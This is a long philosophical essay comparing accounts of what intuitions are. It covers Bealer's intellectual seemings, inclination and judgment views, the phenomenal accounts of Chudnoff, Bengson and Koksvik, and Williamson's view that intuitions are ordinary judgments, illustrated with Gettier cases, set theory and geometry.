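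The comprehension principle is a problem for Earlenbaugh and Molyneux's view that intuitions are inclinations to believe, because some people say they find the principle intuitive but are not at all inclined to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux answer that inclinations compete. A dieter may be inclined both to eat a cake and to refuse it, and the net inclination is the stronger of the two. Similarly, someone who knows Russell's proof has a net inclination to reject the principle, but still has a weaker inclination to believe it.

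Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think that anyone who has an intuition is at least somewhat inclined to believe it, even if a stronger inclination wins out. People often find a claim intuitive without being at all inclined to disbelieve it, and they often have no inclination either way about some dull question of fact. But nobody seems to find a claim intuitive while having no inclination either way. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux take this as a sign that the intuition requires the inclination.

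This does not follow. Any two of the three claims about sand dunes can be true together, but all three cannot. The pattern may also have a simple explanation. Perhaps only a powerful reason for disbelief, such as Russell's proof, can remove the inclination to believe something intuitive. In that case, anyone who had lost that inclination would be inclined to disbelieve, and nobody would have an intuition without being inclined to believe or disbelieve it.

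### What makes a claim attractive?

Salt is disposed to dissolve because of its structure, and an inclination to believe presumably has some underlying ground too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, those who think intuitions are a distinct kind of state say that an intuition typically grounds the disposition to believe. On this view, people are inclined to believe the comprehension principle because it seems true to them, and the seeming is the intuition.

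Boghossian (2016) uses this point against Sosa. The claim that two circles can have at most two points in common may come to seem obvious to someone who considers it. Boghossian thinks this seeming explains why the person is attracted to assent, so it cannot be the attraction itself. In the same way, seeing the rain explains why the person at the window is drawn to believe that it is raining, but nobody would say that seeing the rain is just being drawn to that belief.

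According to Sosa, consciously understanding the claim produces the attraction. But people understand many claims without being attracted to them. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is easy to understand, but understanding it does not make it seem true. Something more than understanding must explain why the claim about circles attracts people.

This extra factor might be an unconscious process, however, in which case the attraction would be the first thing a person noticed. Harry and his colleagues are like this, since none of them can tell why they are inclined to believe the four claims. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux suggest that being unable to tell why may be what distinguishes intuitions from other inclinations to believe. The person at the window would then have no intuition, because they know why they are inclined to believe that it is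 raining. But the mother would have one, although Sosa's account excludes her.

So the objection to Sosa works only if something conscious comes before the attraction and explains it. Boghossian says that we undoubtedly experience claims coming to seem true, but Williamson reports that he is aware of nothing beyond a conscious inclination to believe.

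## Is there a state of seeming true that is not belief?

Bealer thinks most people can find such a state in themselves by considering one of de Morgan's laws, which take their name from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. One of the laws implies the following, whatever statements P and Q stand for:

If at least one of P and Q is true, then P and Q are not both false.

Bealer (1999) writes in *A Theory of the A Priori* that a law like this often seems neither true nor false at first, but after a moment's reflection it suddenly just seems true. Readers to whom it does not yet seem true can put "Ann is in Leeds" for P and "Bob is in Leeds" for Q. If at least one of them is in Leeds, then they are not both somewhere else.

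On Bealer's account, to have the intuition that p is for p to seem true in this way. By "seem" he means a conscious episode, not the hedge a doctor might make in saying that a bone seems to be broken. He denies that having such an episode takes a magical power or an inner voice. The episode is intellectual, not sensory, because the law could seem true to someone with no sensation or mental image bearing on its truth. So when someone looks out of a window and it seems to them to be raining, they have a seeming but not an intuition. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer allows that sensory and intellectual seemings can occasionally overlap, since two shades of colour can both look different and intellectually seem different to someone.

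According to *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, the word "intuition" can refer to a state, an act or the proposition a person intuits, and Bealer's account is about the act. He can therefore agree with Earlenbaugh and Molyneux that people have intuitions, in the state sense, while asleep.

The de Morgan example cannot show that this act is anything more than judging. Someone to whom the law seems neither true nor false on first reading may not yet understand it. Once they do, they probably believe it straight away, so understanding the law, believing it and finding that it seems true all happen at about the same moment. Williamson could say that they simply became inclined to believe it at that moment. To show that seeming true is something else, Bealer has to compare it with other states.

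### Seeming true and seeming necessary

Bealer's account covers only what he calls rational or a priori intuitions, such as the intuition that if P, then not not P. When we have this intuition, it seems that things could not be otherwise. He contrasts rational intuitions with physical ones, such as the intuition that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it. It does not seem that the house must fall, because we can see that it is possible, in the widest sense, for it to stay put or even rise into the air.

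Newton imagined a bucket of water rotating in otherwise empty space. Bealer thinks we have no rational intuition about whether the water would creep up the sides, because the question is what would happen given the actual laws of nature. Rational intuitions concern whether a situation is possible and whether a concept applies to it. Gettier's readers have the intuitions that Smith's situation could arise and that Smith would not have knowledge in it. Even if it seems true to the mother that her son is innocent, this is not a rational intuition, because it does not seem to her impossible for him to have committed a crime.

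Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, is unsure how to analyse a claim's presenting itself as necessary. Perhaps it seems to the person both that p and that necessarily p, but he takes no stand on this. He also notes a possible exception from Saul Kripke, who argued that someone who introduces the word "metre" for the length of a certain bar can know a priori that the bar is a metre long, although it could have been longer or shorter. If Kripke is right, and if intuition is involved, then not every a priori intuition presents its content as necessary.

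The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simple definition on which a person has the rational intuition that p if and only if it intellectually seems to them that necessarily p. This is too strict for people who have never thought about necessity. A child may find it obvious that if Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. But if a claim can seem necessary only to someone who has the concept of necessity, the child may have no rational intuitions at all. The definition is also too strict for intuitions about what is possible. It implies that a reader of Gettier has the intuition that someone could be in Smith's position without knowing only if it seems to them that this is *necessarily* possible, which few readers are likely to have considered.

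Joel Pust, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed a definition that avoids both problems. On this definition, a person has the rational intuition that p if and only if at least one of these is true:

1. It intellectually seems to them that p, and if they were to consider whether p is necessarily true, it would intellectually seem to them that it is.
2. It already intellectually seems to them that necessarily p.

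The child now has a rational intuition if the claim about heights would seem necessary to her once she considered the question. Her expectation that the house will fall is not a rational intuition, because on reflection it would not seem to her that the house had to fall.

A drawback of Pust's condition is that whether someone is having a rational intuition may depend on how things would seem if they considered whether the claim is necessary, and they may not be able to tell this from their present state of mind. Dispositional accounts face the same difficulty. A child without the concept of necessity would first have to acquire it, so the condition classifies her present state by how things would seem to a more sophisticated thinker. If her thoughts about the heights and the house are alike until someone asks her about necessity, then rational and physical intuitions may be the same kind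 of state, about different sorts of claim.

### Bealer's contrasts

Bealer denies that intuitions are beliefs mainly because people can have one without the other. For example, he has the intuition that the comprehension principle is true but does not believe it. He also describes several ways intuitions behave differently from beliefs, judgments, guesses and hunches. Hunt argues in *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis* that only the contrast with guesses succeeds.

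One difference between intuitions and hunches is that intuitions resist correction. Suppose I hide a coin in one hand and you have a hunch that it is in the left. According to Bealer, it does not seem to you that the coin is there, and your hunch disappears when I show you the coin in my right hand. But the comprehension principle still seems true after we learn that it is false.

Hunt takes Bealer to be arguing that beliefs give way to better evidence and intuitions do not, so intuitions are probably not beliefs. He doubts both premises. Intuitions may give way too. A committed utilitarian may eventually stop finding it wrong to kill one person to save five, and a materialist, who thinks that everything is physical, may stop finding it possible for exact physical copies of us to lack consciousness. Some beliefs also resist evidence. Some smokers keep their favourable beliefs about smoking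 whatever they learn, and many people go on believing that the world is just. Intuitions might therefore be beliefs that resist evidence.

These examples show that resistance to evidence is a poor way to identify intuitions. But Bealer does not need it to identify them, since one person who has an intuition without the corresponding belief is enough to show that the two are different. The stubborn smoker is not such a person, because he still believes that smoking is good for him. Hunt replies that a few examples, perhaps all from mathematics, would leave open whether other intuitions are beliefs. This is a fair point about the intuition that Smith doesn't know, since most people who have it also believe that he doesn't. Bealer would have a stronger case if he could point to a philosopher who defended the old definition of knowledge, and so believed that Smith knows, but to whom it still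 seemed that he doesn't.

The coin example also compares an unusually weak hunch with an unusually persistent intuition. The mother, by contrast, might still feel that her son was innocent after the police had shown her his fingerprints. Bealer gives a better example, in which a logic student has to say in an exam whether the de Morgan claim is true. The student might have a hunch that it is, or it might actually seem true to her. Many people will recognise this difference, but someone who doubts that there are seemings could say that the student is merely more confident in the second case.

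Bealer next contrasts intuitions with beliefs, which he calls "highly plastic". He says appeals to authority can get a person to believe almost anything, at least briefly, but seldom weaken intuitions so readily. He invites readers to try to weaken their intuition that their favourite Gettier case could occur. But Hunt points out that teachers sometimes have to coach students into having the right intuition about a Gettier case, which looks like an appeal to authority combined with some cajoling. Experimenters have also found that the order and wording of cases can change the intuitions people report. And some beliefs, such as the belief that other people have minds, are very hard to shake.

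Bealer concedes that philosophers disagree about how plastic, or easily influenced, intuitions are, and claims only that as a family they are less plastic than the associated beliefs. Hunt objects that this difference would not tell us whether a particular state was a rather plastic intuition or a rather firm belief. That alone does not refute Bealer, since two kinds can differ on average even if the difference doesn't let us classify each member. Oaks live longer than birches on average, though nobody could identify a tree just from its age. But firmly and loosely held beliefs would also differ in plasticity, so finding such a difference between intuitions and beliefs would be weak evidence that they are different kinds of state.

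The experiments on order and wording are not decisive either. If a student changes her answer to please a teacher, Smith's case may still seem the same to her. But if defenders of Bealer dismiss reports that change as never having been reports of genuine intuitions, they can no longer cite the stability of the remaining reports as a discovery.

Bealer also claims that intuitions have a narrower subject matter. We can judge, guess or have a hunch about almost anything, but it cannot intellectually seem to someone that there are billions of brain cells. Nor do we have intuitions about whether it is unwise to put a finger in an electrical socket, though that is common sense. Hunt accepts that intuitions are only about a priori and necessary matters, but says that this does not make them a separate kind of state. He invents the word "hannch" for a hunch about such a matter, for example that a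 certain argument for God's existence is sound. A hannch is still a hunch. This objection is convincing, especially since Bealer uses "intuition" only for seemings that present their content as necessary, which already rules out most subjects.

Hunt does accept that guesses differ from both beliefs and intuitions, because guessing involves some choice. Someone who has to say which hand a coin is in can pick one, but nobody can choose what seems true to them.

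### Are intuitions in good order?

Bealer also says that intuitions are like sense experiences in that one person's intuitions about cases are largely consistent, other people's intuitions largely corroborate them, and observation seldom, if ever, disconfirms them. Hunt disputes this comparison, which he treats as part of the argument that intuitions are seemings. He says that philosophers spend much of their time finding conflicts among their own intuitions and abandoning some of them. He also doubts that two intuitions can usually agree or conflict without a theory to connect them. Suppose someone finds it right for a bystander to push one man off a bridge to save five people, but wrong for a doctor to kill one patient to save five. A utilitarian will see a conflict, but someone who thinks that doctors have special duties may not.

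Hunt thinks a better mark of the senses is that several of them can support the same conclusion. A blindfolded person who feels a round object can take off the blindfold and look at it to check its shape. He says that using one intuition to check another is more like feeling the object again and again. Inventing more Gettier cases does not help, because they all prompt the same intuition.

This may be too pessimistic, since someone who finds it intuitive that three things and two more make five can also check this by counting pebbles. In any case, these objections mainly concern whether intuitions are good evidence. According to *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)*, Bealer uses consistency, corroboration and confirmation to test whether we should stop counting something as a source of evidence. A state could fail all three tests and still be distinct from belief, as déjà vu presumably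 is.

### From "not a belief" to "primitive"

Bealer concludes that intuition is a natural propositional attitude of its own kind, not reducible to anything else. By "natural" he means that it is not an artificial attitude, such as believing a proposition that happens to be Fermat's Last Theorem. He says his discussion "hardly proves" this conclusion but makes it very plausible.

Bealer argues by eliminating the alternatives. One is that an intuition is a background belief coming to mind. He has believed for years that the comprehension principle and the laws of classical logic cannot all be true. If someone asks him about this, the belief comes to mind, but no intuition comes with it, and the principle and the laws all still seem true. He also believes that he was not born on Mars, and has no intuition about that either.

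People can also have intuitions about questions they have never considered. Bealer imagines students with no training in logic who hear the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven." On one reading the sentence is false, since there could have been fewer planets. On another it is true, because it is about the actual number of planets, eight (nine when Bealer was writing), and eight is necessarily greater than seven. The students had no belief about whether the sentence has two readings, but after some reflection the good ones see both. This is a strong argument against identifying intuitions with background beliefs, but it doesn't count against Ludwig's view that an intuition can be a new judgment.

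Even if intuitions are not beliefs, they may not be primitive. Regretting that it is raining is different from believing it, but the regret might just be that belief together with a wish that it were not raining. An intuition could similarly combine familiar states, such as an inclination to believe a claim and a feeling that it is obvious. Bealer points out that someone whose mind is full of other things can have inclinations about numbers but no intuitions about them. This does not rule out the combination, because such a person would have the inclinations without having the feeling at the time.

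### Judging instead of seeming

Pickford (2019), in *Intuition as a Capacity for a Priori Knowledge*, proposes that to have the intuition that p is to judge that p, without inferring it, by exercising one's ability to use the concepts involved. On this view, intuition requires no special state. Just as a person who can add uses that ability to give a sum, a person who has the concept of knowledge uses it to judge that Smith does not know. Ludwig's view is similar, but Pickford calls intuitions fallible, because tiredness or an incomplete grasp of a concept can interfere with the ability. His view can therefore accommodate Frege's mistake more easily than Ludwig's can.

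Pickford has to explain why people say that a claim seems true when they do not quite believe it. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that understanding what it is for something to look green requires understanding what it is for it to be green. Someone in poor light might say that a tie looks green to avoid committing themselves to its being green. Pickford thinks that "it seems to me that p" is likewise a cautious way of asserting that p, and that any felt difference between an intuition and a judgment is a difference in confidence.

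This fits people like Williamson, who notice no special experience when they consider Gettier's story. It does not fit Bealer, who is sure that the comprehension principle is false and so is not cautiously asserting it. Pickford describes this as a case in which thorough reflection diverges from a momentary judgment. But then Bealer would have to judge the principle true while knowing it is false, which is the contradiction that Nimtz avoided by appealing to inclinations. Pickford also says that an intuition that p is a disposition to judge that p when asked whether p. But Bealer would say no if asked whether there is a set for every condition.

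Pickford also takes a rational intuition to be a reflective judgment that something is necessarily true and a priori. To have one, the child who finds the claim about heights obvious would need the concept of the a priori as well as the concept of necessity. Pust's conditional might help here too, but with the same drawback.

### Could an experiment settle it?

Bealer says psychologists have not tried to find out whether their subjects are having intuitions in his sense, and that designing experiments to do so will be "a delicate matter". Hunt thinks researchers could in principle investigate whether intuitions give way to evidence, but their subjects would need enough training to understand the evidence. The subjects would also have to remember accurately intuitions they might have lost long ago, or the researchers would have to follow them for years.

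Before students take a course on set theory, researchers could ask them how true the comprehension principle seems and, separately, how strongly they believe it. They could ask both questions again every year after the students learn Russell's proof. A professor could also falsely tell other students that Smith does know, and researchers could check whether the students' beliefs change more than how the case seems to them. Such a study would help to settle how often intuitions outlast beliefs, and whether they do so outside mathematics. It would be informative only if researchers did not use resistance to authority or evidence to decide which answers reported genuine intuitions, since that would guarantee Bealer's result.

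It would be harder to find out what the students were reporting, because Bealer's view and Earlenbaugh and Molyneux's view predict the same answers. If most of the students said that the principle still seemed true after they had stopped believing it, Bealer would say they were having an intellectual seeming. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux would say they still had an inclination to believe it, which Russell's proof outweighed.

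## Are intuitions experiences like perceptions?

Bealer gives examples of seemings and says that they are not beliefs, guesses or hunches, but he says little about what they are. Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, objects that this leaves the nature of intuition unexplained. The phrase "it seems" doesn't help much, because people use it in so many ways. Bengson (2024), in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, imagines someone who has slogged through a complicated proof and says "It seems that the formula is indeed a theorem", meaning only that they are inclined to believe it. Berghofer (2021), in *Intuitional Learning*, objects that an intuition can involve more than a claim seeming true. When he has the intuition that 1 + 1 = 2, he also seems to be aware of why it must be true.

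Philosophers who want a fuller account of intuitions usually start from perception. Koksvik (2017), in *The phenomenology of intuition*, recalls that around 2010 he and two other philosophers independently argued that intuitions resemble perceptual experiences in what it is like to have them, which philosophers call their phenomenal character or phenomenology. The three disagree about what the resemblance is.

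### Awareness of what makes a claim true

In *What Intuitions Are Like*, Chudnoff (2011) starts with a man facing a red wall. The man can learn the wall's colour by seeing it or, if he is blindfolded, by being told. To isolate what seeing adds, Chudnoff borrows a variation from the philosopher John Foster, in which the blindfolded man is clairvoyant and learns the colour just by turning his attention to the wall, without testimony or inference. It still does not feel to him as if the wall and its colour are there before his mind. Chudnoff calls this missing feature presentational phenomenology.

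Chudnoff calls an experience presentational with respect to a claim if the claim seems true to the person and they also seem to be aware of something that makes it true. When you look at your red car, it seems to you that the car is red, and you seem to see its redness, which makes the claim true. When you look at the speedometer, you may seem to see that the car is going 60 miles an hour, but the display only indicates the speed and doesn't make that claim true. It does make it true that the speedometer reads 60, so your experience is presentational with respect to that claim. Chudnoff thinks every intuition is presentational with respect to at least part of its content, though the awareness is intellectual rather than sensory, as it is in perception.

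Egler, in *The Problem of Intuitive Presence*, retells an example from Chudnoff's later work, the claim that two different circles can have at most two points in common. You picture a small circle sliding towards a large one. At first they share no points, then they touch at one, then they cross at two. As the small circle moves inside the large one, they touch at one point again, and then share none. At some stage it may strike you that they could never share a third point, whatever their sizes. On Chudnoff's account, the claim now seems true to you, and you also seem to be aware of what makes it true, which is presumably what it is to be a circle.

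Someone could also use algebra to conclude that two distinct circles share at most two points. Let the circles have radii R and r, with centres at (0, 0) and (d, 0). Any common point satisfies x² + y² = R² and (x − d)² + y² = r². Subtracting the second from the first gives x = (d² + R² − r²)/(2d), so all the common points lie on one vertical line, which can cross a circle at most twice. (If the centres coincide, the circles share no points unless they are the same circle.) A person might check every step of this proof and believe the result without having the experience that picturing the circles can produce.

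Most people would accept the following theorem only on testimony. If the corners of a four-sided figure all lie on a circle, the products of its two pairs of opposite sides add up to the product of its diagonals. For example, a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 has diagonals of 5, and 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 5 × 5. A pupil may understand this theorem and firmly believe it because she read it in a textbook, just as the blindfolded man believes that the wall is red because he has heard that it is. But she does not seem to be aware of anything that makes the theorem true of all such figures.

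Chudnoff uses this difference against doxastic accounts that add conditions about where a judgment comes from, such as Ludwig's. He says judgments lack presentational phenomenology, whatever their source. His account also allows for false intuitions. People can seem to see a rocket when there isn't one, and Bealer can likewise seem to be aware of something that makes the comprehension principle true, although nothing does.

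Some intuitions, such as the intuition that we ought not to lie, don't appear to involve any awareness of what makes them true. Chudnoff offers several explanations. A person may be recalling a belief they once formed through an intuition. The awareness may be obscure, like seeming to see a friend across a dark, smoky club. Or the person may be aware of what makes a closely related claim true. For example, someone who has the intuition that nothing differs from itself may be aware of what makes everything identical to itself. Bengson objects that people find it obvious that it is right to protect their children from lethal danger, but often have no idea what makes it right. He thinks the same is true of Gettier cases.

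Chudnoff could reply that readers dimly grasp Gettier's own reason for the verdict on Smith, which is that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he doesn't know about. This is plausible for some readers. But if dim awareness is enough, and so is awareness connected with a nearby claim, it is hard to see what anyone could report that would count against his account.

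Chudnoff also thinks intuitions are made of thoughts and mental images. These can amount to an intuition when they come together in the right way, just as hearing a series of notes can amount to hearing a melody if the earlier notes raise expectations that the later ones fulfil. He thinks this is why people who look for an intuition alongside their thoughts may miss it. Koksvik asks why intuitions about circles and about murder should feel alike if they are made of such different thoughts. Chudnoff answers that they are organised alike, but he does not say how in his 2011 paper.

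### Presenting and representing

Bengson does not require any awareness of what makes a claim true. He divides mental states with content into three groups. A hope that there is an apple on the table has that content but does not represent the world as containing the apple. A belief that there is an apple there does represent the world that way. Seeing an apple there both represents the world that way and presents it as being so. Bengson compares the difference between believing and seeing to the difference between being under the impression that something is so and having the impression that it is.

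In one of Bengson's examples, a person has memorised that the square root of 2209 is 47 but has no impression that it is when they think about it. In another, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan noticed that his taxi was number 1729 and saw at once that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bengson believes this too, but it was presented only to Ramanujan. Presentation does not require rich sensations. For example, it can be presented to you that your thumb is above your forefinger when your hand is behind your back.

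Bengson does not claim to define presentations, but he lists their characteristic features:

- They are conscious, and their contents can be false.
- They are baseless, because the person does not consciously form them on the basis of other mental states.
- They are gradable, since something can be presented vividly or hazily.
- They are involuntary. A person can choose what to imagine or guess, but not what strikes them as true.
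- They are compelling, in that they tend to incline people to believe their contents.
- They are rationalising, in that they make believing their contents seem fitting to the person.
- They can be inexplicit, because people cannot always put what is presented to them into words.

The last feature is meant to distinguish presentations from seemings, since Bengson thinks people can always state what seems true to them. He imagines a moral philosopher who intuits that something is wrong with an action, but finds "impermissible" too strong and "bad" too weak. Later she reads the word "unfitting" and realises that this is what she intuited. She may be right, but the word might instead have prompted a new, more precise intuition.

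Bengson uses two other characters to separate presentations from inclinations to believe. One is a philosopher who is certain that everything is physical. It still strikes her that an exact physical copy of a person could lack consciousness, but she no longer feels any inclination to believe it. The other is a scientist who recognises that new evidence refutes his theory about the disappearance of a locust species. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he is so attached to it that he still feels inclined to believe it.

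Earlenbaugh and Molyneux could say that the philosopher has a weak inclination, outweighed by her stronger convictions. Chudnoff's reply is that if the inclination is conscious, she should be able to notice it, and if it is unconscious, it cannot be her intuition, which is conscious. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux would reject the second claim, since they think intuitions can be unconscious, but they would still have to explain what happens when the possibility strikes her.

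Bengson also disagrees with Chudnoff about which is more basic in an experience, the things it presents or the claims it presents. Chudnoff thinks that a perceptual experience presents claims as true because it presents objects and their features. Bengson asks us to imagine seeing a red sphere and a green cube, which then swap colours. We are aware of the same objects and colours each time, but different claims are presented as true. Chudnoff could answer that we are aware of different things each time, because the sphere's redness is not the cube's redness.

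### Presentations or inferences?

In his later essay, Bengson argues that presentations explain how philosophers respond to imaginary cases and general principles. He lists ten observations that any theory should explain. It often strikes people that something is so, and this response is conscious but involves no conscious step from premises to conclusion. The response may or may not lead to a belief, and it may concern fantastic situations or conflict with what the person previously thought. People treat these responses as justifying beliefs, often with great confidence, although they often can't find other support that is as strong. A belief formed this way may take almost no effort or a great deal of reflection.

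The rival theory is that philosophers infer their verdicts from what they already believe. Bengson objects that this theory leaves out the way a verdict strikes someone. It also fits poorly with verdicts that overturn a person's earlier views or come without conscious reasoning. The usual kinds of inference, such as generalising from past cases, also don't support as much confidence as philosophers have in their verdicts. He thinks we should expect all this if the verdicts are presentations. He adds that some presentations come only after long preparation, and cites Plato, who wanted students to spend ten years on advanced mathematics.

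This argument works well against the theory that philosophers consciously infer their verdicts, but less well against the theory that they infer them unconsciously. Unconscious inference could draw on some of a person's beliefs to overturn others, and it would explain why people can't say what their verdicts rest on. Bengson allows that unconscious processing may cause intuitions. The argument also does little to show that the responses are not felt inclinations, since Harry, the philosopher whose colleagues share his unexplained inclinations, would make many of the same observations about himself.

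### A push to believe

Koksvik agrees that intuitions are experiences and identifies three aspects of what they are like. The first is pushiness. When it seems to you that anything red is coloured, you feel pushed to believe it, and it would take effort to suspend belief. It takes no such effort with a claim you are merely considering. The second is objectivity, meaning that the claim seems to be about how things are independently of you. Someone may strongly prefer cold, clear autumn days to warm, overcast ones, but the preference seems to them a matter of taste. The third is valence, which is whether the claim seems true or false. The claim that torturing the innocent is permissible seems false to most people.

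Koksvik says that a state like intuition but without the feeling of objectivity is wishful thinking, and that one without the push is a conscious belief. Perceptual experiences have both features, but what they are like also depends on their content, since seeing a red ball is different from seeing a green one. He holds that what it is like to have an intuition does not depend on its content in this way.

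Koksvik thinks that pushiness explains how two intuitions can be equally clear but differ in strength, which the other two accounts do not explain. Someone may have a clear but weak intuition that it is permissible to torture one innocent person to save twenty others. If the number saved is a thousand, the intuition may be just as clear but much stronger. Bengson says that intuitions can be more or less vivid, but both of these are vivid. According to Koksvik, Chudnoff has no way to explain the difference.

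The push resembles Sosa's conscious attraction to assent, but Koksvik treats it as one aspect of an experience that also seems to be about objective facts. Koksvik also argues that if intuitions were beliefs, we would have to criticise people as irrational when we know they are not. Bealer, for instance, is not irrational when the comprehension principle seems true to him. But Bengson's philosopher is a problem for Koksvik too. If she feels no temptation to believe in unconscious copies of people, it is unclear that anything is pushing her. Koksvik could say that her push is too weak to notice, or that she no longer has the intuition.

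### Comparing experiences

The three accounts all need some reason to think that these experiences exist. Their defenders often use an argument from phenomenal contrast, which compares two mental episodes that are supposed to differ only in the alleged experience:

1. A person first considers the claim about circles without any view on it, and then has the intuition that it is true.
2. Overall, the two episodes feel different to the person.
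3. Nothing else that affects how the episodes feel has changed.
4. So the intuition is an experience with a feel of its own.

The clairvoyant case has the same form, with seeing in place of intuition. The third step is the weak one. Chudnoff describes someone picturing a circle and folding it along its diameters, until suddenly his thoughts "click together" and it appears to him that every diameter is a line of symmetry. But by then he has probably also formed a judgment, become more confident and felt some satisfaction, so someone who thinks intuitions are judgments can agree that the two episodes feel different.

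Koksvik, who published a critique of phenomenal contrast in 2015, describes a similar problem with the view that each thought has a feel of its own. Opponents of that view accept that thinking one thing almost always feels different overall from thinking another, but they attribute the difference to mental images, bodily sensations, moods or emotions. Koksvik also says that philosophers have no authoritative method for finding out what an experience is like, so there may be no agreed way to settle a dispute about two such episodes. He still believes that intuitions have a distinctive phenomenal character, but without such a method it is hard to convince someone who does not find that character in their own experience.

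### Learning to have an intuition

A better comparison would involve someone who believes the claim throughout. Berghofer gives an example based on how people learn to perceive more than they could before. Tanya meets identical twins who look the same to her, but after five years in a relationship with one of them, she finds that they look different. In one experiment he cites, people practised spotting tiny misalignments between lines. After 2,000 to 2,500 responses, the smallest misalignment they could detect had shrunk by about 40%.

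Berghofer thinks that people can learn to have intuitions too. Suppose a pupil believes that 2 is the only even prime number, but only because her teacher told her. Then someone reminds her that every even number is divisible by 2, and she suddenly sees why no other even number could be prime. Berghofer concludes that she has gained an intuition, since she already understood and believed the claim.

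However, she may have taken a premise from the reminder. Any even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2 as well as by 1 and itself, so it is not prime. If she thought this through, she consciously inferred the claim, and we would not usually call the result an intuition. Berghofer accepts that proving and intuiting may coincide when a proof is simple enough to take in at once.

But following a proof does not always make a theorem intuitive. Mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, by dividing the problem into 1,936 cases. Berghofer points out that someone who had checked every case would know that the theorem was true but still would not find it intuitive. The difference between knowing the theorem and finding it intuitive is real, but it may lie in how well the person grasps the reasons for the theorem. The pupil may also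 have improved by grasping the reasons better.

Berghofer also thinks the comparison with perception has limits. Tanya saw the twins both before and after she learned to tell them apart, but the pupil had no intuition until the end. When Berghofer sees a black book on his desk, he doesn't see why it must be there, but he does seem to see why 2 + 3 must be 5. He therefore rejects the view that intuitions and perceptual experiences have the same phenomenal character.

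### More than we picture

The comparison with perception also creates a puzzle. When you look at an apple, you seem to see a whole apple, although light reaches you only from the front of it. The problem of perceptual presence is to explain why we seem to see more than our senses take in. Egler argues that anyone who thinks intuitions are like perceptual experiences faces a similar problem, the problem of intuitive presence. For example, you picture one pair of circles at a time, but it strikes you that no two circles could ever meet at three points.

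Egler finds the same gap in Gettier-style stories. It strikes most readers that Smith doesn't know, but the story does not strictly rule out that he does, as Williamson's example of the friend in the personnel office showed.

Egler doubts that an unnoticed belief or inclination fills the gap, because some people have an intuition without being inclined to believe it. His example is Frank Jackson, who came to reject his own conclusion about Mary but still finds it intuitive that she learns something when she first sees red. Mental images cannot fill the gap either, since nobody can picture every pair of circles.

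Egler prefers an enactivist answer, which gives actions a fundamental role. Enactivists say that we seem to see a whole apple because we know how its appearance would change if we moved around it. Similarly, the explanation for the circles might be that we know what would happen if we moved or resized them in our imagination. This is promising, but that ability could also produce an ordinary judgment about all circles, with no special experience.

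The puzzle is most serious for Chudnoff, who thinks that mental images can be part of an intuition. He could say that the person seems to be aware of what it is to be a circle, and not just of the circles they picture. He would then have to explain how picturing a few circles can make the person seem aware of that.

### Intuitions in everyday life

Bealer limits rational intuitions to what seems necessary, but none of the three later definitions does. Bengson also counts physical intuitions, such as Bealer's example that an undermined house will fall. Koksvik's examples include the intuition that people prefer less pain to more, and the false intuition that the sentence "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled" is ungrammatical. The sentence is grammatical and describes a boy who fled, chased by a man whom the girl saw.

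Moffett (2025), in *The Indispensability of Intuitions*, agrees with Bealer that intuitions are sui generis, but he does not focus on a priori subjects and argues that intuitions are familiar throughout our mental lives. He thinks that refusing to rely on them would undermine our knowledge on a very broad scale. If he is right, a critic cannot dismiss intuitions as a peculiar habit of philosophers. But his argument requires the everyday states to be of the same kind as a reader's response to Smith, and many of them might be only quick recognition or habit.

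On all three accounts, the person who looks out of the window and sees rain is in a state like an intuition, but a sensory one. This explains why the claim that it is raining can be just as immediate as an intuition without being one, which definitions based on belief had trouble explaining. The mother is harder to classify. If it merely comforts her to think that her son is innocent, she does not have an intuition. But if his innocence strikes her as a fact and she feels pushed to believe it, the fact that the police could check does not rule out an intuition on Bengson's or Koksvik's account. Chudnoff's account probably does rule one out, since she does not seem to be aware of anything that makes her son innocent.

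## Is "intuition" only a name for ordinary judgment?

Bengson, Chudnoff and Koksvik disagree about what intuitions are like, but they all think there is an experience to describe. Timothy Williamson doubts it. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he writes that "so-called intuitions are simply judgments (or dispositions to judgment)". On his view, readers of Gettier's story who judge that Smith doesn't know are doing the same thing as a teacher who decides that a pupil only guessed the right answer. Neither the content of the judgment nor the thinking behind it has to be peculiar to philosophy.

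So far this resembles Lewis's remark that intuitions are opinions. But Williamson also explains why philosophers use a special word for something so ordinary. The explanation goes back to Williamson (2004), *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. What philosophers call intuitions are applications of our ordinary capacities for judgment.
2. Philosophers think of them as intuitions when they have in mind a particular kind of scepticism about those capacities.
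3. This scepticism pushes them to change what they count as evidence. Instead of the claim that Smith does not know, they offer the claim that they are inclined to judge that he does not.
4. They feel this push because they assume that people should be able to identify their evidence without any problem.
5. Nobody can meet that standard, so philosophers should resist the push and go on using facts about knowledge as evidence about knowledge.

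### The retreat to one's own mind

A sceptic can challenge someone who looks out of the window and says that it is raining in the same way. When the sceptic suggests that she might be dreaming, she retreats to saying that it looks to her as if it is raining. The sceptic will grant this, but will then question every way of getting from how things look to what the weather is. Williamson thinks philosophers get into the same trouble when they retreat from claims about Smith to claims about their own inclinations.

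Williamson blames Evidence Neutrality, the idea that people can in principle decide without controversy whether any given proposition is evidence. Borges (2008) discusses it in *Williamson and the "Judgment Skeptic"*. Williamson rejects it because a determined opponent can dispute anything, and none of our beliefs would pass if we had to persuade every opponent that our evidence was good. Scientists don't usually think they have to answer every doubt about their data. So he thinks we can sometimes legitimately use a proposition as evidence even though someone in the argument denies it.

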